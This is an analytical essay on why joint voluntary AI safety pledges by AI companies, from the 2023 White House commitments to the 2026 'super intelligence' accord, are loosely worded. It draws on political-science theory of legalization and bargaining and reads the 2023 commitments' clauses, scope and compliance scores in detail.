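# Why safety pledges signed by many AI companies are loosely worded

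## The pledges, and what makes their wording loose

A voluntary AI safety pledge is a public text in which companies promise to take precautions with the AI systems they build, such as testing them before release or guarding them against theft, although no law requires the promise. A company can issue a pledge alone. In a joint pledge, rival companies sign the same text, usually because a government has brought them together. That government, the convenor, wants a text on safety that the companies will sign.

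Three joint pledges made since 2023 deal with frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available (the exact boundary differs between pledges). Seven companies signed the first, a set of voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, in July 2023. Eight more signed in September 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024, after launching Apple Intelligence (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*). In the preamble to *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the White House presented the commitments as a first step towards binding obligations. The companies intended to keep to them until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force.

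The British and South Korean governments organised the second pledge, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, for the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024. Sixteen companies agreed to it: nine from the United States, two each from South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, and one each from Canada, France and China (TechRepublic, *AI Seoul Summit*). The two governments valued that spread enough to put it in the headline of their announcement, the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). In February 2025, MLex (2025) reported that four more companies had joined: Nvidia, the Californian firm Magic, and the Chinese firms MiniMax and 01.ai.

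On 29 September 2026, President Trump convened a meeting at which he and executives of six companies signed the third pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. That same day, he ordered federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The accord is two pages long, and one page contains only signatures, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Other executives attended but did not sign, including Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

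| Pledge | Date | Convenor | Signatories | Length | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House voluntary commitments | July 2023 | US government (Biden) | July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI. September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI. July 2024: Apple | About 1,200 words, plus a preamble of about 370 | Eight commitments on safety testing, security and public trust |
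| Frontier AI Safety Commitments (Seoul) | 21 May 2024 | UK and South Korean governments | May 2024: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI (US); Naver and Samsung Electronics (South Korea); G42 and Technology Innovation Institute (United Arab Emirates); Cohere (Canada); Mistral AI (France); Zhipu.ai (China). February 2025: 01.ai, Magic, MiniMax, Nvidia | About 900 words | Each company publishes a safety framework, its own document on how it will assess and limit severe risks |
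| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | 29 September 2026 | US government (Trump) | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | One page, plus a page of signatures | Four layers of control, from internal monitoring up to a committee of the board |

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI have signed all three pledges. Amazon and Microsoft signed the first two but not the third. The totals (sixteen, twenty and six) are only a rough guide to a pledge's breadth, meaning how many of the relevant firms sign. Wang and colleagues point out that some companies on the 2023 list largely do not develop models, so a promise to guard a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training, which a thief would need to copy it) barely applied to them. A pledge signed by six companies, including most of the strongest developers, may cover more of the danger than one signed by sixteen that include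 several software vendors.

### What "voluntary" means

All three pledges are voluntary in the narrow sense that the text contains no penalty for a company that signs and then does not do what it promised. According to Wang and colleagues, this allows a company to stay out altogether, sign and change nothing, carry out only part of the pledge, or carry it out in a way that nobody outside can verify. Fortune's *Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI agree to follow AI safety rules* (2023) observed that some of the first commitments called for outside oversight without any detail on who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. Three years later the accord provided for an external auditor at each company, but no common auditor or single method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and probably none of the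 three pledges is more binding than that.

A law can require companies to do what they have pledged voluntarily. California's Senate Bill 53, quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. A company that promised a framework at Seoul may therefore also be legally required to have one in California. That obligation comes from the statute, and the pledge itself remains unenforceable.

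The pledges carry no penalty for breaking them, but that is a separate matter from how loosely they are worded. "I will be at the station at nine" is an exact promise even if nothing happens to the person who breaks it, and a law with heavy penalties can still be very vague.

### Obligation, precision and delegation

*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) sets out a standard scheme in political science for rating international agreements. It has three dimensions: obligation, precision and delegation. Each is a matter of degree and can vary without the others.

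Abbott and colleagues define obligation as the extent to which a rule legally binds those who accept it. Their scale starts with unconditional duties that the parties clearly intend to be legally binding, followed by duties with reservations and escape clauses. Next come hortatory duties (the articles of the International Monetary Fund require members only to "endeavor" to adopt certain economic policies), then recommendations, and finally texts whose drafters expressly deny any legal intent. Every clause of every AI pledge sits at or near the bottom of this scale, so it cannot distinguish one clause from another. Here, obligation will instead mean how firmly the wording ties the signatory to the act, from "believes it should" at the loose end to "will" at the firm end. This difference matters even where no court is involved. Abbott and colleagues note that parties to a non-binding text can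 still make normative claims on each other and resort to political remedies, and it is much easier to accuse a company of breaking a pledge if it said it "will" do something.

A clause is precise to the extent that an outsider can tell whether the signatory has kept it. *The Concept of Legalization* ranks rules by precision. The most precise raise only narrow questions of interpretation, less precise ones leave broad areas of discretion, and the least precise are so general that nobody can tell whether a party has complied. For instance, the labour agreement attached to the North American Free Trade Agreement required its parties to "provide for high labor standards", and reasonable people could disagree about whether Mexico or the United States had done so.

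The third dimension is delegation, meaning whether the parties have given an outsider, such as a court, an arbitrator or an agency, the authority to interpret the rules, apply them and settle disputes. Delegation matters here mainly because an outsider's rulings can make an imprecise rule more precise. The Sherman Act, the basic American antitrust law, forbids conspiracies "in restraint of trade". That phrase is vague, but over many decades judges have turned it into a body of fairly definite precedent. Without such an institution, the party governed by an imprecise rule usually gets to interpret it, as a company does with an AI pledge it has signed. A pledge therefore needs precise wording more than a statute does.

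An invented clause may make the three ratings concrete:

> Each company will publish the results of its safety tests within 30 days of releasing a frontier model.

Its obligation is as firm as a pledge allows, because the verb is "will", with no qualifier such as "where appropriate" or "subject to commercial considerations". Its precision is fairly high because it sets a 30-day deadline, but it leaves open which models count as frontier models and whether a one-page summary counts as "the results". These are what Abbott and colleagues call "substantial but limited issues of interpretation", the second-highest level of precision on their scale. There is no delegation, because the clause appoints nobody to rule on whether a one-page summary is enough, so the company decides for itself.

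Each rating can change without affecting the other two. Replacing "will publish" with "believes it should publish" would sharply lower obligation but leave the deadline just as exact. If "promptly" replaced "within 30 days", the pledge would be less precise but its verb would be just as firm. Delegation would rise if the companies added a sentence giving a standing panel the power to decide what counts as a result. Having an outside laboratory run the tests would not raise it, because the laboratory examines the model and has no authority over what the clause means. Similarly, a pledge that mentions an independent auditor involves delegation only to the extent that the auditor may decide what the companies owe.

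Real agreements show the same independence. The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere is legally binding and quite precise, but delegates almost no authority. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a settlement between the Western and Soviet blocs on security and cooperation in Europe, was expressly not legally binding but was moderately precise. The 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment was also non-binding, yet Abbott and colleagues call it remarkably precise. They suggest that its proponents presumably thought precision would give it more political weight. So the fact that the AI pledges are voluntary does not by itself explain their vague wording. Clumsy drafting also seems an unlikely cause, since imprecision in treaties is generally deliberate. Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, argue that states and firms alike often prefer the softer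 arrangement.

### Weak clauses and vague clauses

The scheme deliberately leaves out how much a rule demands. Abbott and colleagues set this aside as part of a rule's content, which is reasonable because a binding treaty and a non-binding declaration can contain the same demand word for word. But an assessment of safety pledges has to include stringency, which is how much a clause demands beyond what a firm already does (treaty scholars call it depth). If every signatory already publishes its test results within two weeks, the invented clause above will not change what any of them does, even though it is firm and precise.

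Precision and stringency are easily confused, because people complain of both defects in the same words: the pledge is "toothless", or "watered down". A footnote in *The Concept of Legalization*, which credits the example to the legal philosopher Fred Schauer, shows how far they can come apart. Suppose that drivers on a certain road normally do 50 miles per hour. A sign with a limit of 55 is precise, and nobody slows down. A sign that reads "drive slowly" is imprecise, but if these drivers take "slowly" to mean ten miles per hour below their usual speed, they will do 40. The vaguer rule has the greater effect. (The footnote goes on to warn that for most rules generality is likely to invite self-interested readings, unless some outsider has the power to interpret them.)

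There are accordingly two quite different ways for a clause to be loose. A weak clause clearly demands little:

> Each company will run at least one safety test before it releases a frontier model.

A vague clause can be read as demanding much or little:

> Each company will test its frontier models adequately before it releases them.

A pledge to test is clear but weak, because almost any single test satisfies it and every serious developer met that standard long ago. A pledge to test "adequately" is vague, because it might require a week of automated checks or a year of trials by outside specialists. One practical way to tell whether a clause is weak or vague is to ask a strict reader and a lenient one what a company would have to do to break it. The clause is weak if both describe something that no signatory was ever likely to do, and vague if their answers differ widely.

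Whether a clause is weak or vague affects how much a signature means. A critic can see at once that a weak clause promises very little. A vague clause is harder to judge, because a company already inclined to be careful may hold itself to the strict reading, while a reluctant one adopts the lenient reading and can plausibly claim to have kept its word. Without delegation, nobody is in a position to correct the reluctant company. But a vague clause, unlike a weak one, still has a strict reading that a later critic, regulator or employee can insist on.

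Low obligation is a separate defect. "Each company believes it should withdraw any model that fails an outside test" describes a drastic step quite clearly, but does not commit the companies to taking it.

Complaints about loose wording in the AI pledges are easy to find. Wang and colleagues, who tried to score companies against the 2023 commitments, judged the wording often vague about both what a commitment was for and what would satisfy it. One obvious possible cause is the number of signatories. If a convenor needs every company on its list to sign, the text has to be acceptable to even the least willing. This lowest-common-denominator drafting could produce weak clauses, which demand only what the most reluctant company already does. It could also produce vague clauses, which each company can read in its own way, a practice diplomats call constructive ambiguity. But the looseness may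 have other causes. Perhaps nobody yet knows how to write an exact test for some of the dangers, and perhaps companies would keep their options open just as carefully in a document they signed alone. It is therefore an open question how much of the looseness comes from having many signatories, and whether the breadth a convenor gains justifies the loss of precision.

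## Why a text that every company must sign follows the least willing one

### The law of the least ambitious program

When a measure needs the agreement of all significant parties, and they judge it only on its own merits, "collective action will be limited to those measures acceptable to ...". Arild Underdal, a political scientist at the University of Oslo, called this the law of the least ambitious program in a 1980 book, which Hovi and Sprinz quote in *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program* (2006). Underdal studied negotiations over catch limits in the north-east Atlantic. Before coastal states gained control of the waters up to 200 miles from their shores, much of the ocean's fish was common property, and a limit on catches usually needed the consent of every important fishing nation.

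In a later conference paper, *The New Law of the Sea and Ocean Management*, Underdal wrote that the fate of a measure depended on the party least enthusiastic about it. That party can change from one measure to the next, and he described negotiations stalling under a "rotating veto". The same can happen with a pledge that has several clauses. A company that publishes its model weights for anyone to download may object to a duty to guard weights but welcome outside testing, while a company that keeps its models closed may take the opposite view. If each gets its way on the clause it dislikes, the finished text is looser than either would have accepted as a whole.

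Underdal also assumed that parties weigh the consequences of a deal and care only about their own gains and losses. The second assumption fits rival companies rather badly. A company might accept an expensive testing duty because it would cost a competitor even more, or refuse a cheap one because it would help a competitor catch up.

He also allowed for exceptions. Other parties can persuade a reluctant one, pay it or put political pressure on it. They can also link issues, so that it concedes on one in return for a gain on another. In 1998 he added that only a pivotal party, one the agreement cannot do without, has a real veto. Hovi and Sprinz give the example of the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, which took effect even though the United States had repudiated it.

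A voluntary pledge needs no minimum number of ratifications, so a company can block one only if the convenor insists on its signature. Underdal's law therefore applies to a pledge only to the extent that the convenor insists on particular companies. The accord of September 2026, for example, went ahead without Microsoft and Amazon, as Stan (2026) reports in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*.

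The political scientist George Tsebelis developed a related idea, the veto player, meaning a person or body whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. Tsebelis argues in *Veto Players* that large changes become harder as veto players become more numerous or their views grow further apart. When parties disagree, Underdal expected the least ambitious proposal to win, whereas Tsebelis expects the status quo to have the advantage, and the status quo may be quite ambitious. In 1996–97, for instance, Britain proposed limiting the powers of the European Court of Justice, and the unanimity rule helped to defeat the proposal. Hovi and Sprinz conclude that unanimity can protect a strict rule once it exists. AI pledges get little of that protection, because a company can drop a voluntary promise, or sign a looser one later, without anyone's consent.

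### Five firms and one testing duty

Suppose a convenor wants five firms to sign a precise duty to test their models before release. On a shared ten-point scale of strictness, the firms' ceilings, meaning the strictest precise duty each will accept, are 9, 7, 6, 4 and 2. A duty at level 6 gets three signatures and a duty at level 4 gets four. To get all five, the convenor has to go down to level 2, which makes the clause weak.

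By Underdal's law, the least willing firm determines how strong the text can be, however many firms sign. Adding firms still tends to weaken the text, because a larger group is more likely to include a very reluctant one. If each firm's ceiling, the strongest text it would sign, fell at random between 0 and 10, the lowest ceiling would average about 3.3 among two firms, 1.4 among six and 0.6 among sixteen. Real convenors do not pick firms at random, but larger groups probably still tend to produce weaker texts.

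Now suppose the strictest firm will not sign anything below level 5, perhaps because it has told customers and staff that it is unusually careful, and a public promise at level 2 would look like an endorsement of that level. It now has a floor as well as a ceiling. A precise text for all five firms must be at or above the highest floor and at or below the lowest ceiling. The highest floor is 5 and the lowest ceiling is 2, so no level works for everyone. The convenor can lose the strictest firm and write a weak clause, or lose the two most reluctant firms and write a duty at level 5 or 6.

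Or it can stop being precise. Consider this clause:

> Each company will carry out appropriate testing before it releases a frontier model.

All five firms can sign this because each can read "appropriate" as describing the tests it already runs, from the strictest firm's long programme to the most reluctant firm's quick check. Each reading falls between the least and the most that the firm is willing to promise, so no firm has to change anything. If the only constraint had been that some firms would not promise much, the clause would have been weak but clear. It is vague because it also has to suit a firm that will not be seen promising little.

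How vague the text must be depends partly on how the firms' ceilings are spread. Kassab's *Agree to Disagree?* analyses environmental agreements between countries whose institutions differ in capacity. It finds that raising participation takes more ambiguity when capacities are evenly distributed, but that more precision is likely to raise it when they are skewed, with most countries bunched together. The five firms' ceilings are spread fairly evenly. If they had been 9, 9, 8, 8 and 7, the convenor could have had a precise text at level 7 that all five firms would sign.

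Linos and Pegram (2016), in *The Language of Compromise in International Agreements*, distinguish three ways to bridge such a gap: vagueness, options and caveats. For example, if a draft treaty requires states to destroy 1,000 tons of a dangerous chemical, negotiators can change the amount to "substantial quantities", ask states only to "make efforts to" destroy 1,000 tons, or exempt them where their national security is at stake. In each case, an observer who learns that a state has destroyed 500 tons can no longer tell whether it complied. A convenor could loosen the testing duty in the same three ways, with "appropriate testing", "will endeavour to test" or "will test where commercially practicable".

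The vague clause gets every firm to sign only if two further conditions hold. First, the strictest firm must care more about the wording it signs than about what its rivals do. If it mainly wants to make the others test at level 5, "appropriate" gives it nothing, and it should refuse to sign. Second, the most reluctant firm must expect that nobody will hold it to the strict reading. If a standing panel had the authority to decide what "appropriate" means, that firm would risk a ruling at level 6 and might well refuse to sign. A convenor who relies on vague words to collect signatures therefore also has a reason not to give anyone the authority to interpret them.

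### What the convenor wants

A convenor could publish a strict text with only three signatories, but its incentives mostly favor a looser text with more. Journalists and voters can count the signatories in a few seconds, so a missing company embarrasses the convenor on the day of the announcement. Noticing that a clause has no deadline takes a close reading, and may not happen until someone tries to check, perhaps a year later, whether a company has kept it.

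A fixed summit date strengthens a reluctant company's bargaining position. Ministers have already invited the press, so the convenor loses much more than the company if there is nothing to announce. The company can wait until the last week to ask for a looser word such as "appropriate", when the convenor has no time left to bargain.

Convenors also want the text to sound ambitious. Trump described the one-page accord of 2026 as "almost like a constitution", according to the Hindustan Times, and hardly anyone would say that of a page that openly set the requirement at level 2. The convenor therefore has its own minimum for how ambitious the text sounds, but not for what it requires anyone to do. This can produce a vague clause even if every firm would happily have signed an openly weak one.

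### What could raise the lowest limit

Underdal's exceptions suggest two ways a convenor might get stronger commitments. It could make signing more attractive to the reluctant firm, for example by offering government contracts or intelligence about attempts to steal its models. It could also link several issues, so that a firm accepts outside testing in exchange for a concession on publication. Underdal thought such package deals may be easier in stable relationships between two or a few parties, so a summit text with sixteen companies from six countries is a poor setting for them.

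Isolating the least willing party can also get it to concede. In the 1980s the European Community negotiated limits on pollution from large power stations and factories under a unanimity rule, and Britain was the least ambitious member. Hovi and Sprinz recount that other members compensated Britain's former allies until Britain stood alone, and that the British government then chose to concede. The tactic failed on catalytic converters for small cars because too many governments were reluctant. That dispute ended when the Community moved from unanimity to majority voting. A convenor cannot outvote a company, but it can announce that it will publish the strict text with whoever signs, which is a similar approach.

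A credible threat of regulation makes refusing to sign more costly. Suppose that each point of stringency costs the most reluctant of the five firms one unit and that signing earns it goodwill worth two units, so its ceiling is 2. The government then says it may legislate if the pledge fails, and the firm sees a one-half chance of a law at level 6. Refusing now has an expected cost of 3 units, so the firm will sign anything up to 2 + 3 = 5. The threat raises the other firms' ceilings in the same way, and all five firms, including the one with the floor, can now sign a precise text at level 5.

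The sum assumes the firm believes that its own refusal could lead to the law and that only a text with real content will prevent it. If "appropriate testing" would satisfy the government just as well, every firm that finds level 5 expensive will prefer the vague clause, and the threat will produce quick signatures but no stricter commitments. The threat may also be weak from the start. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms of the 2026 accord as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord mentions that its measures could one day enter law, but a reluctant company had little reason to fear that this would happen soon.

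### Rival explanations

None of this proves that seeking signatures made the AI pledges loosely worded. There are at least five other possible explanations, including some good ones.

The science is still too immature for anyone to state a test score above which a model is too dangerous to release, as an engineer can state the load at which a bridge will fail. A number chosen too early may be worse than none. Canfil (2026), in *Convergent Flexibility*, argues that attempts to minimise ambiguity in international law can hinder its application to new technologies. He tested the idea in an experiment where participants defended their professional legal opinions, and with research on two breakthroughs in chemical weapons, "super tear gas" and the nerve agent novichok. He distinguishes two kinds of flexibility, one of which leads to disputes, so he does not defend all loose wording. His argument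 is a serious reason to leave technical limits open, but a much weaker reason to leave out a date for publishing results or the name of the person who must receive them, because neither depends on any discovery about AI.

Companies also have a legal motive for loose wording. A company that publicly promises a particular test and then skips it may face a claim that it deceived customers or investors. Its lawyers will therefore prefer a word like "appropriate" to a deadline like "within 30 days", even if its engineers are willing to commit to the deadline.

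Competition law might also explain some of the loose wording. Rivals that promise one another to hold back products until those products meet a common standard are restricting supply, which could violate the Sherman Act even if their reasons are good. Announcing the pledge at a White House ceremony does not by itself exempt them. This could explain caution about clauses on delaying or withdrawing models, but it hardly explains why a duty to describe one's own tests should be vague.

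Haste may also explain some loose wording. Mark Zuckerberg reportedly pitched the 2026 accord at a state dinner for President Xi and then drafted it himself, according to Stan, so the definitions probably did not get months of work. But hurried drafting should scatter loose wording through a text, whereas bargaining should concentrate it on the points in dispute. Linos and Pegram studied a hurried text, the Paris Principles of 1991, which are guidelines on how countries should design national human rights institutions. A handful of people who did not represent governments settled what went into it in three days, with very little information. Some safeguards got firm wording and others flexible wording, but the two groups were about equally controversial and equally common in existing institutions.

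The last possible explanation is that all the firms want to avoid regulation. Even the strictest would then prefer a text that looks responsible but binds nobody, because it hopes this will keep legislators away, and no reluctant firm would be holding the others back. Zuckerberg's reported part in the drafting fits this explanation, since a signatory that writes its own duties has little reason to make them strict. It also fits Underdal's explanation, since a drafter who needs five rivals to sign will leave out whatever he expects them to reject.

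### Predictions that separate the causes

If a joint text is worded loosely to win signatures, it should be looser than the policies its leading signatories publish alone, and it should become looser as more reluctant firms join. It should also be loosest where the firms differ most. Linos and Pegram point out that negotiators who compromise through wording often keep firm language for minor matters. The other causes should produce different patterns.

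| Cause | Joint text looser than leading signatories' own policies? | Looser as reluctant firms join? | Where the loose wording should be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for signatures | Yes | Yes | Clauses on which the firms differ most |
| Immature science | No | No | Technical limits and test methods |
| Legal exposure | Somewhat, because a company can tailor and amend its own policy | No | Promises that a court could easily check |
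| Competition law | Yes | No | Clauses on delaying or withdrawing products |
| Haste | Yes, if companies took longer over their own policies | No | Anywhere |
| Shared wish to avoid regulation | No, if their own policies serve the same purpose | No | Outside oversight and penalties |

Comparing a pledge with the companies' own policies is the easiest test, because both are public. It is less decisive, though, because three of the rival causes could produce the same gap between them. Seeing how a pledge changes when reluctant firms are added would provide much stronger evidence. The ideal evidence would be successive drafts showing which company asked for each change, but such drafts seldom become public.

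Companies that signed the 2023 and 2024 pledges late joined after the texts were finished, so they could have loosened the wording only if the drafters had them in mind from the start.

Comparing pledges does not test this explanation cleanly. Other things being equal, the 2026 accord, with six signatories, should be tighter than the Seoul text, with sixteen, but the convenor and the prospect of regulation had also changed. In any case, the number of signatories is only a proxy for the strictest wording that the least willing company will accept. One very reluctant company among six would weaken the text as much as one among sixteen.

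Companies also write vaguely when they write alone. Their own safety frameworks use words such as "sufficient" and "appropriate" where an outsider would like a number, even though no rival had to agree to those documents. The need to win every company's signature therefore cannot explain the looseness that a joint pledge shares with these frameworks. It can explain at most the extra looseness of the joint text on the same subject, and haste and competition law could account for part of that.

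## Broad duties and a narrow scope: the 2023 White House commitments

The eight White House commitments of 2023, each with a headline and a paragraph of explanation, mix firm promises with very loose ones, sometimes in the same paragraph. Under the third, which is among the firmest, companies "will treat" unreleased model weights as core intellectual property and give access only to staff whose jobs require it. The seventh, on the risks AI poses to society, contains no promise that a company could clearly break.

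The table shows the firmest and loosest wording of each commitment in the July 2023 White House text. Red-teaming, the subject of the first commitment, means deliberately attacking a system to find out how it could cause harm.

| Commitment | Firmest promise | Loosest wording | Limited by the scope clause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | A testing regime, using outside experts, for major new releases | "Significant attention" to five listed risks | Yes |
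| 2. Information sharing | Set up or join a forum | The forum "can facilitate" sharing | No |
| 3. Security of weights | Access only for staff who need it | An "appropriately secure environment" | Yes |
| 4. Outside reports of flaws | Offer prizes for finding flaws, or add AI to an existing prize scheme | No minimum size for the scheme | Yes |
| 5. Marking AI-made audio and images | Build a marking system and a detection tool | No date for building either | Yes |
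| 6. Public reporting | A report for each significant new release | Tests of dangerous capabilities only where "responsible to publicly disclose" | Yes |
| 7. Research on risks to society | None | "Commit generally to" | No |
| 8. AI for social problems | None | "Agree to support" | No |

### How the clauses leave room

In the seventh commitment, which has the most general verb, companies "commit generally" to empowering their trust and safety teams (the staff who deal with abuse of a product), advancing safety research and privacy, and protecting children. The clause is vague, so readers could disagree about whether a single partnership with a children's charity would satisfy it or the product itself would have to change. The word "generally" also weakens the obligation.

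Several clauses use open lists, introduced by "including" or "such as". An open list can widen a duty but sets no minimum for any item on it. The red-teaming clause is better because it names five kinds of risk that every testing regime must cover: weapons, cyberattacks, a model's use of tools and physical systems, its ability to copy itself, and harm to society such as discrimination. An outsider with access to the test records could see whether a company had tested a model's ability to copy itself, but not whether it had given this "significant" attention.

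Companies have to engage with governments and work with standards bodies only "as appropriate". The commitment on information sharing is even looser. A company must establish or join a forum that "can" help its members share information about dangers, but it meets the commitment even if it never shares anything with the other members.

The clause on insider threats is unusual in requiring a company to protect its model weights in a way consistent with how it protects its most valuable trade secrets. This standard is more precise than "appropriate", since an auditor could compare the two sets of protections. But a company with lax security everywhere can keep the promise with lax security for its weights.

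None of the commitments has a deadline. For example, the companies agreed to watermark content, which means hiding a signal in a picture or recording so that software can detect that a machine made it. This duty applies only to systems introduced "after the watermarking system is developed", so a company that takes five years to develop one does not have to mark anything in the meantime.

Most of the commitments also don't require a company to report on its progress. The sixth requires companies to publish reports, including descriptions of their red-teaming procedures, but they don't have to report on information sharing, for example, or the security of model weights. In December 2024, about 17 months after Amazon signed, the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, was still emailing the company's press office to ask what progress it had made (Brennan Center,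 2025).

Even the end date is loose, because the text does not specify which government's regulation would replace the commitments. A company could argue that a European law, or a law in a single American state, had ended its commitments.

### What the text leaves out

The seventh and eighth commitments are loosely worded even though the companies presumably had little to bargain over, since no AI company opposes protecting children or curing cancer. This fits badly with the idea that the search for signatures caused the looseness, because the loosest wording should then be where the companies disagreed most. More likely, the convenor wanted the text to mention popular subjects, and nobody took much trouble over what the companies would do about them.

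The commitments give no guidance, however, on the most divisive subject, which was whether to let anyone download and modify a company's models. Ee and O'Brien point out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the companies differed substantially on this. Meta had released some of its most advanced models this way, while most of the others were more reluctant and sometimes cited the danger of misuse. The security clause covers only "proprietary and unreleased" weights, so Meta could sign it without changing its release policy. The companies promised no limits on wide distribution of a model that could threaten national security, though Tim Fist, a fellow at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, thought there should probably be some (CNAS, 2023).

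Ee and O'Brien note that the text also does not specify how red-teaming results should affect the decision to release a model, or even whether senior managers must see the results before release. A company could discover that its model gives serious help to someone building a weapon and release it anyway without breaking the first commitment. Competition law could also explain this gap.

The companies also promised nothing about marking AI-written text. Text is hard to watermark, but Ee and O'Brien could not tell whether technical or political difficulties led to the omission.

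The July fact sheet announcing the commitments made them sound considerably firmer than they were. In the fact sheet, reproduced in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), an entry in an online archive of AI policy documents, the companies commit to testing their systems "before their release", but the commitment itself requires testing "for" major releases without specifying when. According to the fact sheet, users will know when content is AI-generated, but the detailed duty covers only sound and images. The companies also agree in the fact sheet that it is vital to release model weights only intentionally and "when security risks are considered", but the security commitment sets no condition for a deliberate release.

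### What the record shows about the negotiation

According to the official account of how the text came about, the President and Vice President met the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI in May 2023. The White House then hosted a further meeting, at the companies' request, on cybersecurity threats and best practices. AGORA's copy of the fact sheet shows that the administration had consulted 20 other governments about the commitments by the time they were announced on 21 July, including those of Australia, Brazil, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom.

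The fact sheet does not name a drafter or record any change that a company requested, so it does not show whether Meta, for instance, asked for the word "unreleased" or the drafters added it because they expected Meta to object. Three of the first seven signatories (Amazon, Inflection and Meta) were not among the four companies at the May meeting. This is consistent with four companies discussing an early text that the convenor then adjusted for others, but equally with officials writing the text alone and circulating it to all seven.

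### Which models counted

The most important limit on the commitments is a scope clause near the top of the text. Under this clause, commitments that mention particular models apply only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The clause lists GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2 as examples of the frontier. The duties tied to particular models therefore covered no released model on the day of the announcement.

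There was a reasonable case for applying these duties only to future models. A company cannot test a model before release once it is on sale, and the most worrying unknown dangers were probably in models still to come. But that does not explain why a company could not offer prizes for flaws in GPT-4 or publish a fuller report on it, when millions of people were already using the models that these duties left out.

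The word "current" can also refer to either July 2023 or the day of each release. On the first reading, the bar stays at the level of GPT-4, and more new models pass it as the technology improves. On the second, the bar rises with the industry, and only a model that beats every other company's best is covered, so a company that always releases the second-best model in the world never has a covered model. The text also offers no way to measure "overall" power, and a model that is mediocre at most tasks but exceptionally good at biology could be dangerous without being covered.

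Eight more companies signed a new version of the commitments in September. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) applied the model-specific duties to models more powerful than "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment", whereas the earlier text had used the industry's best model as the threshold.

For example, suppose everyone agreed on a scale of overall power on which the leading company's best model scores 100, the highest of any released model, and a second company's best model scores 70. In the table, "current" means as of the day of release.

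| New release | Covered by the July clause? | Covered by the September clause? |
|---|---|---|
| Leader releases a model at 110 | Yes | Yes |
| Second company releases a model at 85 | No | Yes |
| Second company releases a cheap model at 60 | No | No |
| Leader has an unreleased model at 130 and releases one at 110 | Yes | No |

The September clause is stricter for a company behind the frontier, because every model that improves on the company's own best comes within scope, even if rivals passed that level long ago. The last row is an exception. The July examples refer to "released" models but the September clause refers to models "produced", so a leading company with a stronger unreleased model could argue that a lesser model was outside the scope, even if that model was the most powerful ever released. The drafters probably did not intend this, and it matters only for a company at or near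 the frontier. The September documents also do not make clear whether the first seven signatories took on the new wording.

### Did more signatories loosen the text?

The number of signatories had more than doubled, from seven to 15, and for most of the new ones the change of scope made the text stricter. This fits poorly with a simple theory in which every added signatory makes the text looser. The eight newcomers included Adobe, Palantir, Salesforce and Scale AI, none of them likely to build the most powerful model in the world. Under the July clause, they could have signed without ever having a model that the commitments covered. The White House had an obvious reason to prevent this, because critics could easily have ridiculed eight more promises that applied to no product.

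Other changes in September made the text looser. A new sentence in the preamble stated that "different AI actors have different responsibilities" and tied each commitment to the capabilities of the system. The red-teaming commitment required companies to attend to the five listed risks only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". Red-teaming and information sharing also had to be consistent with privacy laws, regulations and "contractual obligations".

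Some of this is sensible. A company whose model only makes pictures has little reason to test whether it can design a pathogen, and "where relevant" lets the company skip that test. But the company decides what is relevant. The reference to contracts is harder to defend, since a company writes its own contracts and could agree with a customer to keep test results secret. That exception would be particularly useful to companies that sell mainly to businesses and governments, as several of the newcomers do.

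The September text is therefore mixed evidence. It added qualifications, as one would expect if a convenor were accommodating new signatories, although nobody has shown that the newcomers asked for them. But it also widened the scope clause, which made the commitments stricter. Underdal's law is consistent with both changes, since companies behind the frontier may not have minded a wider scope if the duties within it were light and easy to qualify.

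### Scoring sixteen companies

Wang and colleagues have made the most thorough attempt to find out what the signatories did. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, taken from the text's wording, and applied them to 16 companies (the 15 signatories of 2023 and Apple). A company got a point for each indicator if its own published material showed it had done what the indicator described. The researchers counted evidence up to 31 December 2024 and excluded leaks and press reports.

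The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83.3%), followed by Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Apple scored lowest, at 13.3%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

A company could score zero on this scale and still have kept its promise, because outside the sixth commitment the companies had hardly promised to publish anything. Security is the clearest case, since a company has good reasons not to describe how it protects its weights. The security commitment has some of the firmest wording in the text, but its average score was the lowest, at 22.9%, and ten companies scored zero. (The paper's abstract gives 17%, which is the average if Palantir scores zero; the detailed tables give Palantir full marks.) Without a reporting duty, outsiders cannot tell how much of the low score is due to poor security rather than discretion.

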